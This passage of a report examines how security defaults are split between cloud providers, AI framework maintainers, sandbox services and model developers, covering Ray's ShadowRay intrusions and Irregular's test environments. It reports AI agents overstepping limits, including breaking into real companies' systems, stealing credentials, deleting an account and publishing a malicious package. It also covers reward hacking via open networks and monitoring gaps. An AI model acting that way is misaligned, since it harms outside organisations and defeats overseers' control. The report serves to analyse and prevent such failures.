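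AWS then began to make the choice for its customers by making the safer service the default. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), a new edition of Amazon's version of Linux made this change in March 2023 and the web console's quick-start launches followed in November. AWS planned the same for new types of machine from mid-2024. The share of machines that required the safer service rose to 21% in late 2023 and 32% in September 2024. By 2025 it was half, according to Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025).

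Growing awareness of the problem probably helped, and Datadog's sample of customers may have changed, but the ages of the machines suggest that defaults account for much of the improvement. In 2024, 42% of machines less than two weeks old required the new version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. The year before, the figure for machines over a year old had been 13%. Owners were getting safer settings on new machines but rarely updating old ones.

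Storage followed a similar course, but less completely. In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that keeps a bucket private even if its owner sets a permission that would make it public. The setting became the default for all new buckets in April 2023 (AWS, *Heads-Up*), but existing buckets stayed as they were (AWS, *Advanced Notice*, 2022). Microsoft made a comparable change to its Azure cloud in November 2023.

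| Share in Datadog's samples | Default changed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 machines requiring the safer metadata service | In steps from late 2022 | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| S3 buckets with a public access block | April 2023 | 52% | 72% | 79% |
| S3 buckets open to the public | April 2023 | no figure | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure storage containers open to the public | November 2023 | no figure | 5% | 2.6% |

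The lock spread quickly, but the share of S3 buckets that were open hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Some owners presumably wanted their buckets open. Others may have forgotten about old buckets that the new default did not apply to. The data also lack a figure for 2022, so they cannot show any immediate effect of the April change.

The Azure figures look better, since the open share almost halved in the year of the change. But a default for new accounts can lower the share without closing any existing containers. If 5 containers in 100 are open and stay open, the share falls to 2.6% once new closed containers bring the total to about 192. This would explain the whole drop only if the number of Azure containers nearly doubled in a year, which is possible but a lot of growth, so some owners probably closed old containers too.

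Providers' defaults also appear to affect how customers secure AI services. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 97% of organisations using Microsoft's Azure Foundry had kept the long-lived access keys that Azure creates automatically. On Amazon's Bedrock, where customers have to request such keys, only 17% of organisations used them. These figures measure slightly different things, because the Azure figure may include keys that customers never use, though a thief could still use them. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini also used long-lived keys, so convenience matters as well as defaults.

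The evidence favours changing defaults over telling customers whose fault a breach would be. The metadata service is the strongest case, because a fix existed, it would have cost most customers nothing, and 93% of machines were still without it after a very public punishment. However, this comparison somewhat understates what blame can achieve, because the bank's fine was aimed at a customer and did little for other customers. Criticism of the provider may have been more effective. AWS released its fix within weeks of the senators' letter, though it never said the letter prompted the release and had probably been building the fix for longer.

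### From optional to mandatory

In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of companies that stored data with Snowflake, a cloud data business. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. About 165 organisations received warnings that they might be affected. Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but customers had not turned it on for the accounts that the thieves entered.

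Under the shared responsibility model, this clearly fell to customers, who are responsible for logins even when they use finished software. Snowflake still made MFA the default for human users in accounts created from October 2024, and in December it announced a schedule for ending password-only logins in existing accounts too. This went further than AWS's changes in one important respect, because a requirement for existing accounts reaches customers who never revisit their settings.

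Figures from other clouds indicate that many users don't adopt a security control when it is optional. In October 2023, Datadog found that 31% of the AWS users who could log in to the web console with a password had no MFA, and that only one in five organisations on Azure had every user log in with it. Making MFA mandatory closes that gap if there are few exceptions. The usual exception is automated programs, which can't answer a prompt on someone's phone and so need another kind of credential.

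Google proposes to improve on shared responsibility with "shared fate", which *SecGenAI* describes as "collaborative risk management". The provider stays involved in the customer's share of security by supplying safe defaults, tested configurations for customers to copy, and help getting cyber insurance. The insurance is the most novel part, since it gives someone other than the customer a financial reason to care whether the customer's settings are secure.

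Google's default settings have a mixed security record, even though the company says it shares its customers' fate. Datadog credits both Google and Microsoft with enforcing metadata protection that AWS had left optional. But in 2024, 33% of Google's virtual machines had sensitive permissions that came with a default account, down only slightly from 37% a year earlier. In 2023, 13% of Google's machines were exposed to the internet, compared with 7% of Amazon's and 3% of Microsoft's, and Datadog suspected that Google's ready-made firewall rules were part of the reason.

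### Responsibility charts for AI

Several organisations have adapted the cloud responsibility chart for AI. Microsoft's version has three layers. The usage layer covers the people using an AI system and the rules they follow, the application layer covers the program built around the model, and the platform layer covers the model and the computers that run it. As in cloud computing, customers who buy a more finished product have fewer duties. A company using Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, has far fewer than one that runs its own model on rented machines.

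The platform layer of Microsoft's chart has entries for training data governance, model tuning and computing infrastructure, but no separate entry for training environments or RL frameworks. An environment runs code and needs network rules, unlike a file of examples, so treating it as training data would miss what makes it risky, even though labs buy both from the same vendors.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. It divides 243 controls in 18 areas among cloud providers, model providers, companies that combine models into services, application providers and customers. This improves on a two-party split, but the named roles don't include environment builders or framework maintainers, so their work would fall to the model provider by default. That is not a problem for a lab that builds everything itself. But a lab that buys 5,000 tasks from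 a vendor would have to write its own contract term requiring the vendor to declare what network access each task needs.

The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, has taken on a risk map that Google developed. The map comes somewhat closer, because it treats model frameworks and their code as a component with its own risks, and does the same for training and evaluation. But as Google first published it, the map assigned controls only to those who create models and those who use them, which leaves out a framework maintainer who never trains a model.

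The omission is understandable because these charts are mainly for companies that buy AI and want to know what they still have to secure, and such companies rarely run reinforcement learning. But one group can hand a sandbox manager like ROCK to another without an egress policy, and neither could learn from these three charts which of them should have written it.

### Where the comparison with agent training breaks down

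If a cloud customer leaves a storage bucket open, the mistake does no damage until an outsider finds it, and many open buckets go unnoticed for years. A program running in the cloud doesn't look for a way out of its environment, but an agent in training may be rewarded for using a security gap if that leads to a better score.

The reward can be surprisingly strong. In its original form, GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average of its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With n attempts, of which k pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of

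√((n − k) / k)

If 32 of 64 attempts pass, this equals 1. If a single attempt passes, it equals √63, or almost 8. So suppose that a task is too hard for the agent, and one attempt in 64 succeeds by fetching the published solution over a connection that should have been closed. The update favours that attempt about eight times as strongly as it would favour an ordinary success on a task of medium difficulty. (Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, which weakens the effect.)

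The acceptable error rate is different for agent training than for cloud storage. A cloud provider can be fairly satisfied if 98.5% of buckets are closed, because each bucket is a separate target and most will never be attacked. Sandboxes in a training run usually share one configuration, so they tend to be all closed or all open. If the model succeeds through an opening in one attempt, that success also changes the model that makes all the later attempts.

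Training teams also have less reason to notice a problem than cloud customers do. Capital One had a strong reason to want to know about its breach, but a training team whose agent has found the answers online sees the rising score it hoped for.

Cloud defaults are also mostly designed to keep outsiders from getting in, as Block Public Access and MFA do, but an agent's sandbox has to stop traffic from going out. A newly created AWS security group blocks all incoming connections and allows all outgoing ones, which is sensible for a web server that needs to download updates. A team that runs agents on rented machines and accepts this default has no egress control, even though it has a firewall and AWS has done everything it promised.

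The number of parties also differs. The closest cloud equivalent of an environment vendor is an outside company that a customer lets into its account, for instance to monitor its machines. Datadog found that 10% of these arrangements gave the outside company access to all of the account's data or a way to take over the account. The outside company had usually asked for the access and the customer had granted it, so neither had much reason to question it. AWS's two-column chart correctly assigns this problem to the customer, but that does little to help solve it.

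The difference between programs and agents is also shrinking because outside attackers can now use agents. Datadog reported in November 2026 that autonomous agents can link several ordinary cloud weaknesses into intrusions lasting days. Finding an open bucket no longer takes much patience, so an error that might once have gone unnoticed for years is riskier than the older studies imply. Datadog also found that the median number of serious known vulnerabilities in a cloud service rose from 4 to 16 between February and November 2026. Better defaults don't fix vulnerabilities in code, including the code of a package mirror.

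New security defaults can take effect faster in agent training than in the cloud. AWS's changes took several years to take effect because machines and buckets last for years and their owners don't revisit them. Training systems normally create a new sandbox for each attempt and delete it afterwards. If a framework maintainer changed the default to a closed network, the change would apply to every sandbox from the first run after a team upgraded, which could be within a day of the release. However, teams often stay on an old version of a framework to keep their results comparable, and those teams would miss the change.

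## Frameworks that leave network security to their users

A framework maintainer can change a network default for every new sandbox with one release, but some maintainers consider network security their users' responsibility. The best-documented case is Ray, which Alibaba's ROLL uses to spread work across many machines. For two years after researchers complained, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending it work. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, expected users to keep strangers off the network, but many didn't, and intruders took over their machines.

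The problem was with incoming connections in Ray and outgoing ones in ROME. Either kind can stay open when each party leaves network security to another. Ray's case is better documented because its maintainers and their critics argued in public.

### What Ray expects of its users

A Ray cluster is a group of machines running Ray. Engineers can submit any program to it as a job and follow their jobs on a web page called the dashboard. According to *Security*, a page of Ray's official documentation, anybody who can reach the dashboard over the network can run code on the cluster. The maintainers therefore write that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster".

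Ray's maintainers divide responsibility for security between two groups and do not list themselves as a third. Platform providers, who supply the machines, must keep the cluster on a controlled network. Developers, who write programs for Ray, must run only code they trust and decide which jobs need separating. Platform providers then have to supply separate clusters for those jobs, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster.

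In agent training, the rule about trusted code is the hard one. An agent writes its own commands and usually nobody reads them before they run. A framework can respect the rule by sending those commands to a sandbox outside the cluster, as ROLL does with ROCK, but then the sandbox must be unable to reach the cluster's services. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, points out that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. A sandbox inside that boundary would have the same authority, and so would the agent using it. (ROME's agent tried to reach resources on Alibaba's internal network, though the team did not say which.)

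Many engineers run Ray without having chosen it, because their RL framework uses it. Alibaba built ROLL on Ray, and veRL and OpenRLHF also use it. Users of these frameworks mostly follow the framework's own instructions, which can be less cautious than Ray's. In *Multinode Training*, a 2025 guide for veRL, Wu and Su tell users to start Ray with the dashboard listening on every network connection on the machine. OpenRLHF's *Quick Start* gives the main machine's address as 0.0.0.0, which conventionally means "every connection", and has no advice on network security.

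The instructions are safe only if a platform provider has already secured the network. The machines in a cluster have to reach one another, and these settings don't expose the cluster to the internet if it is behind a firewall. Saglam advises users to search their configurations for the dashboard setting and check whether they need it.

### A vulnerability that its maintainers dispute

In late 2023 Anyscale received reports of five vulnerabilities in Ray from Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex. It soon fixed four. The fifth was that Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. It is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

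Anyscale did not consider it a vulnerability, or even a bug, that Ray did not check who was connecting. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. It had considered adding this check, known as authentication, but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect their networks, leaving them with only "the facade of security". Anyscale still accepted that an extra layer could help some users and promised one in a future release.

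Bishop Fox (2023), much like Anyscale, advised users to put clusters on isolated networks and control access by other means. The two disagreed about what should happen to users who didn't.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still marks the entry "Disputed". Its *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) includes the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. The label doesn't mean that either side is right, but Oligo Security, the firm that later found the intrusions, reported that many scanning tools ignore disputed entries and that Google's vulnerability database didn't contain this one at first. A company that relied on such a scanner might not have been warned that its cluster was open.

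### The intrusions, and how many there were

Oligo named the first wave of intrusions ShadowRay and published its findings in March 2024. The earliest sign of intrusion dates from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

The intruders mostly wanted computing power, and they installed cryptocurrency miners on machines with expensive GPUs. They also copied files of encrypted passwords. Oligo found database passwords and working credentials for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on compromised machines. An intruder with one of the Hugging Face credentials could have replaced a company's published models, though Oligo did not show that anyone had done so.

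Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power intruders might have had access to were worth almost a billion dollars. It priced the most expensive kind of machine at $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The intruders' actual profits were probably far smaller than the estimate.

The number of victims is unclear. Oligo wrote of both "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 exposed hosts worldwide that month. These figures could all be roughly right, because a cluster contains many servers but may expose only one dashboard to the internet. With ten servers each, 315 clusters would contain about 3,000 servers.

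In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also written for Oligo, reported a second wave of attacks. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. The size of that increase is uncertain, because a caption in the same article describes it as tenfold, which would put the earlier figure above 20,000. The count also includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that intruders had compromised some of the servers but did not say how many.

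The second group of intruders also mined cryptocurrency, particularly on clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs, and could steal data or flood other websites with traffic. On at least one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a miner was using them. Alibaba caught ROME's mining with a firewall that didn't depend on the training software, and a team that relied only on Ray's dashboard could have missed the mining.

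### Two years to a token, and longer to a default

Anyscale first responded with a script, released in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), that users run on their own cluster to check for open ports. A server outside the cluster then tries to connect and reports any open ports. This tests the live network, but only for users who think to run the script, and Anyscale warned that a clean result was no guarantee because "we can't necessarily know how you have your network configured".

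Ray 2.52 introduced built-in authentication on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after Anyscale had promised it. Each cluster has a token, a secret that every machine and user must present. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that the feature would ship "as an opt-out", which normally means that it is on by default. It was actually off by default, as Saglam confirmed the following August. Anyone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have believed that a new cluster was protected.

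The security firm VulnCheck created a new CVE for this default on the day of the release, but withdrew it six days later at the request of MITRE, which runs the catalogue. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry conflicted with the older one and did not identify "a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". The second reason is troubling because, if the vendor's own model is the standard, a vendor that assigns network security to its users can hardly have an unsafe network default.

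Another flaw then showed that a private network was not always enough. In versions before 2.52, a malicious web page could run code through Ray on a developer's computer, even if the developer had never exposed Ray to the internet. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam wrote that a token would have stopped this kind of attack.

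Anyscale is now changing the default in two steps. Version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters that run on a single machine, and version 2.61 turns it on for all clusters. If a user starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token exists, version 2.59 starts the cluster anyway and logs a warning, according to the Ray documentation. Version 2.61 does not start it until the user creates a token or explicitly switches authentication off, according to later Ray documentation. Machines cannot connect if one requires a token and another doesn't.

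This will break some existing instructions. The command that opens OpenRLHF's quick start and the one in the veRL guide will both fail under 2.61 on a machine without a token. The maintainers can fix this by adding a line that either creates a token or turns authentication off. Most people who copy the instructions will probably end up with whichever option the maintainers choose.

The token never expires, and it travels unencrypted unless the user adds encryption, so the maintainers still tell users not to expose clusters directly to the internet. It doesn't restrict outgoing traffic, and it can't keep an agent out of the cluster if somebody has left a copy in the agent's sandbox.

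### Should Ray have had a safe default from the start?

Anyscale is right that the developers of a general tool can't know their users' networks. The same software runs on a student's laptop and in a large company's data centre, and only the network's operator knows what surrounds it. Platform providers have that knowledge, and some use it. Red Hat enforces Ray's network advice by default in version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform. Anyscale's own hosted clusters had authentication before the open-source version did, which fits its argument because Anyscale is the platform provider there. Authentication was also difficult to add. Oligo reported Anyscale's view that it was complex and might break existing programs, and the failing quick-start commands support this view.

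But the argument that maintainers can't know their users' networks supports the critics at least as well. An authentication token works the same way on every network, so the maintainers could have required one without knowing anything about the user's network. If they couldn't tell whether a cluster had a firewall, they had reason to allow for clusters without one.

A token would probably give some users a false sense of security. But the intrusions show that many others neglected their networks even without a token to reassure them, and so had no protection.

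The misuse was also foreseeable. Oligo asked industry experts about the dashboard and found that they didn't know it accepted jobs. It also noted that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every connection. In a thread on Ray's own forum, *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user said they had blocked outside access to one port by hand and were worried about the rest. The user asked for something "safe-by-default", especially since Ray could run any task on demand.

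In 2023 Anyscale could still argue that careful users were safe and that it had warned the rest. After March 2024 it knew that the warning was not working, yet it took another 20 months to release even optional token authentication. That delay is much harder to defend than the original design. Users who stay on old versions also won't get the new default, just as owners of old storage buckets didn't get Amazon's.

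### Outbound defaults in sandboxes

Sandbox products tend to treat incoming and outgoing traffic differently. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, states that accepting unauthenticated traffic from outside is "never the default". But it leaves customers to restrict outgoing traffic themselves, recommending that they allow anything exposed to the internet only the connections it needs.

The table compares Modal with E2B, another company that rents out sandboxes, and with three toolkits. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. Harbor, from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, runs agent tasks in containers. The entries for Modal, E2B, Inspect and Harbor describe their 2025 versions, and later releases may behave differently.

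| Product | Outgoing access if nobody sets a rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, with its automatic Docker settings | Closed | Environment builder |
| Inspect, with the builder's own Docker Compose file | Open | Environment builder |
| Harbor | Open | Environment builder, in the task's settings |
| Modal | Open | Customer, when creating the sandbox |
| E2B | Open | Customer, when creating the sandbox |
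| ROCK | Not stated in its public guide | Not stated in its public guide |

The two rows for Inspect show that its default network setting depends on what the builder supplies. If the builder supplies only a container, Inspect closes the network. If the builder writes a Docker Compose file, perhaps just to give the task a second machine, Docker's ordinary settings apply and the network is open unless the file closes it. A builder who has used Inspect for simple tasks could easily assume that the network is still closed.

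*Let It Flow* presents ROCK's per-sandbox network policies as a way to limit the damage from "misbehaving or compromised agents", but it too omits the default that applies when nobody has written a policy.

Anyone checking the setting later has to rely on the logs. Ray logs a warning whenever its main machine starts without authentication. With a similar record of each sandbox's network rule, Alibaba's team could have seen whether ROME's rules allowed the traffic or the traffic got out despite them.

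### How a setting goes missing

Suppose a vendor sells a task in which the agent must fix a bug in a public software library. The real fix is already online. The vendor assumes the task will run without a network and writes in the task's notes, "This task needs no internet access."

The model developer loads the task into an RL framework. According to the framework's documentation, the framework sends the sandbox service only the container, the memory and the number of processors, and users are responsible for network isolation. An engineer follows the standard instructions and starts 64 attempts. Because the sandbox service receives no network setting, it applies its default of open network access, which its own documentation describes correctly.

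Two attempts download the published fix and pass, while the other 62 fail. GRPO's original weighting gives each pass a weight of about 5.6, so the update strongly reinforces looking up the answer.

The vendor declared what the task needed, the framework passed on exactly what its maintainers had promised, and the sandbox service applied its published default. All three followed their documentation, but there was still no network boundary because the vendor's requirement was in a sentence written for people, and no program passed it on.

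Under the cloud industry's division of duties, this would be the model developer's fault. That is partly fair, because only the developer had all three documents. But the engineer would have had to notice that something was missing, since there was no line opening the network for a reviewer to spot and the run produced no error.

Several changes would have closed the gap:

- **The sandbox service** could close the network unless a customer asks for access. This works even if everyone else forgets.
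- **The framework maintainer** could add a network setting and refuse to start a task that leaves it blank, much as Ray 2.61 refuses to start without a token.
- **The model developer** could try to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox before the run begins.

The vendor could also put its requirement in a machine-readable field. That alone would have no effect here, because the framework has nowhere to send the requirement, but it would give the framework something to enforce.

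If network access is closed by default, many coding tasks will fail because they can't download packages until somebody opens a route to a package mirror. These failures are easy to find, because the installation stops with an error and an engineer will look into it the same day. Wrongly closing a network is therefore better than wrongly opening one, which is harder to notice because the task runs smoothly and the score may even go up.

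### Why each maker looks to the next

Research on AI engineers suggests a more ordinary explanation for the missing setting than carelessness. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that such questions were outside their responsibility, or that they lacked the power or ability to answer them.

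Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity is useful because a framework maintainer doesn't have to understand every task, and an environment builder doesn't have to understand GPUs. But it also encourages each maker to see harm as the responsibility of whoever comes before or after them in the supply chain. Anyscale's position on Ray fits this pattern closely, as do the parties in the example above.

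The study is limited evidence here because it concerned ethical guidelines in general rather than network settings, and 27 interviews can't establish how common the attitude is. It also can't distinguish engineers who lacked the power to act from those who found it convenient to think they did. Anyscale seems to fit both descriptions in part, since it couldn't configure its users' firewalls but could add token authentication, and eventually did.

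Later interviews point to the same weak spots. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn et al., 2025) found that people could come to rely on one another too much where one party's work meets another's, especially when they knew little about the rest of the chain or when one party had power over another. A developer that assumes a sandbox is closed because the vendor called the task offline is relying on the vendor for something the vendor doesn't control.

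Widder and Nafus's remedy draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability". Each person considers what they can know and change from their position, and what they owe the people they deal with, but isn't expected to foresee everything a system might do. A framework maintainer can't know whether a stranger's network is safe, but can see that the framework has no network setting and can inform the sandbox services it supports.

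## Irregular's test environments and the internet access nobody checked

In July 2026 several AI developers learned that Irregular, an outside company that tests models for security risks before release, had been testing their models on machines connected to the internet. The instructions for at least two developers' models stated that there was no connection. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all entered the systems of real organisations during the tests. One party had written that the network was closed, another ran the network, and nobody checked whether the written description was correct.

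The tests with published descriptions were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic ran its models in these tests without the filters that normally block attacks. The models kept their safety training, but the environment was the only other safeguard against an agent with instructions to attack reaching other people's computers.

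### What Anthropic's agents did

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude entered a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. In four of the six, the systems belonged to the same company.

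Those four runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The agent failed to find the flag on its fictional target, searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent also deleted a user's account. The July report does not mention the deletion.

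In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead, in the hour or less before the registry took it down. The agent used credentials from one of those machines to enter a security company's database.

In the sixth case, an unreleased research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and broke into an outside organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

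Anthropic reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found a further set of runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times as the run went on. Meanwhile, it entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

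Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security and records of reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring because the first pass didn't depend on what an agent had said about its situation, though Claude's review may have. Anthropic found separately that an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The total is therefore four incidents and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

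### Which disclosures belong together

OpenAI's case closely matches the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, although they had been told they had no access to it. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model exploited the real website after mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes this scenario and confirms that it affected "a few" customers. The agent plays the accomplice of a malicious employee who wants data from a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time it missed a little-known domain. Anthropic's agent found accounts in the real company's system that looked like the work of earlier visitors, one of them named "ctf@example.com".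 Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them. (They needn't have been another developer's agents, since Anthropic had four runs of its own against that company.)

Meta's case is less clear. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and described the model's conduct as similar to "previously reported instances", but didn't describe the test scenario. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems.

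Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) names Irregular as the tester. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were "part of the same issue", according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. But the breaches may not all have come from the same scenario, because Irregular's account of the name-matching scenario mentions only two outside sites, which doesn't easily fit the three companies Gemini entered.

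| Developer | Made public | Outside organisations entered | Scenario with the matching name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, and a fourth incident in September | At least four | Opus 4.7 incident only |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Yes, by OpenAI's description |
| Meta | 5 August | One | Not stated |
| Google | 18 September | Three | Not stated |

Anthropic's incidents go back to January, not May as in Constantin's account. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, whereas Constantin has Irregular telling four labs in late July. The order matters because the two companies could do different jobs: a developer found the problem by reading its own transcripts, but only Irregular could warn the environments' other users, because only it knew who they were. Amazon was likewise the only party that could warn the owners of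 open storage buckets.

### Two accounts of one boundary

Both companies accept that the connection should not have been open in these tests, but their accounts differ on other points that matter for deciding who should have done what.

| Question | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the internet reachable? | A "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and a misconfiguration that neither knew about | Access was enabled, unintentionally, though realistic tests sometimes need it |
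| What did the agent know about its target? | No prompt stated which systems were in scope | The instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses |
| How many scenarios were involved? | A different one in each incident | "A single evaluation scenario" |
| What does the episode reveal about the models? | At first little, later two forms of misalignment | Nothing notable about any particular model |

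The disagreement about instructions is probably smaller than it looks. A prompt can include the target's address without forbidding the agent to go anywhere else, so both statements can be true of the same prompt. Alternatively, Irregular may have written a task description and Anthropic a separate prompt around it. Neither company has published the full instructions for the Opus 4.7 runs, where the difference matters most. An agent that had the right internal address and still attacked a public website made a worse mistake than one that had only a name.

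It is less clear how many scenarios were involved. Irregular may be using "scenario" loosely, since elsewhere it places the problem in an "evaluation set" and discusses "one evaluation in particular". But Anthropic's incidents also differ in how the agent's connection was available. In the Opus 4.7 runs the agent's own machine was online, while in two other incidents the connection ran through other machines in the environment. Disabling the scenario is enough if the fault lay in only one, but if several shared a faulty network, every test built on that network needs checking. Irregular reports that it has fixed the issues and that none is active, but it doesn't describe the repair.

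Anthropic maintains that neither company knew the internet was reachable, which leaves it unclear what the "misunderstanding" was. Irregular may have allowed some access for realism without telling Anthropic, which thought there was none. Or nobody may have been assigned to close the connection, and each company expected the other to do it. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the customer. That would help in either case, but it suggests that no adequate document existed before.

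METR may be able to answer some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As Anthropic describes it, though, the agreement covers Anthropic's records and staff, and Irregular is more likely to know who opened the network.

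### Why nobody noticed for half a year

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. It admits this in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers read a random fraction f of all runs, and k runs contain an intrusion, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is

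1 − (1 − f)^k

With six affected runs, a random 1% sample has a probability of 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%, of including at least one of them. A 10% sample has about a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts.

Even these figures overstate how well sampling works. Four of the six runs belong to one incident, so they raise the chance of finding something but not the chance of finding the other incidents. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including the run in which Mythos 5 published its package. The formula also depends on reviewers recognising every intrusion they see, but Anthropic's July search, which was supposed to be complete, missed the January case. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its earlier samples, and a sample that favoured risky tests would do better than a random one. Reviewing a run afterwards also can't undo its effects,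 and the harmful package had reached 15 machines within the hour.

The same small sample would work much better for checking the network. Agents misused the connection in a handful of runs, but it was presumably open in every run with the same settings. Trying once to reach an outside address from any one of those runs would have exposed the problem in January.

Irregular gives several reasons why watching the runs is difficult. Customers typically want results in 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves at least thousands of simulations, which produce more logs than people can read. Because the agent's task is to attack, ordinary security tools flag much of what it is supposed to do. Agents also try unexpected things, so it is hard to define legitimate attacks in advance. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run, after hundreds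 of turns.

Anthropic's own experiments support the complaint about existing tools. When it ran the filters from its released models over the transcripts of the three July incidents, every filter triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one). The filters would have prevented the intrusions, but only by stopping the whole test. In each transcript they flagged more than 40% of the agent's turns, many of them before the agent had reached the internet.

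Irregular's argument is strongest for a monitor that has to judge whether an attack is legitimate, and much weaker for one that only checks where traffic goes. In a test that should have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent is doing with it. The cloud firewall that caught Alibaba's agent didn't need information about the agent's task either. If Irregular had believed the network was closed, an alarm on outside connections would have almost never gone off until an agent reached the internet.

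### From "operational failure" to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, so Claude arguably had an excuse for mistaking real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also noted that its newest model, the research model, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

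By September, Anthropic had changed its view and found two kinds of misalignment in the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was biased reasoning, in which the agent reads the evidence selectively, in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which the agent keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

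Much of the new evidence comes from resampling. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident at a chosen point, sometimes edit what the model has just seen, and let the model continue many times. If changing one piece of evidence changes what the model does, that evidence probably influenced what it did in the incident.

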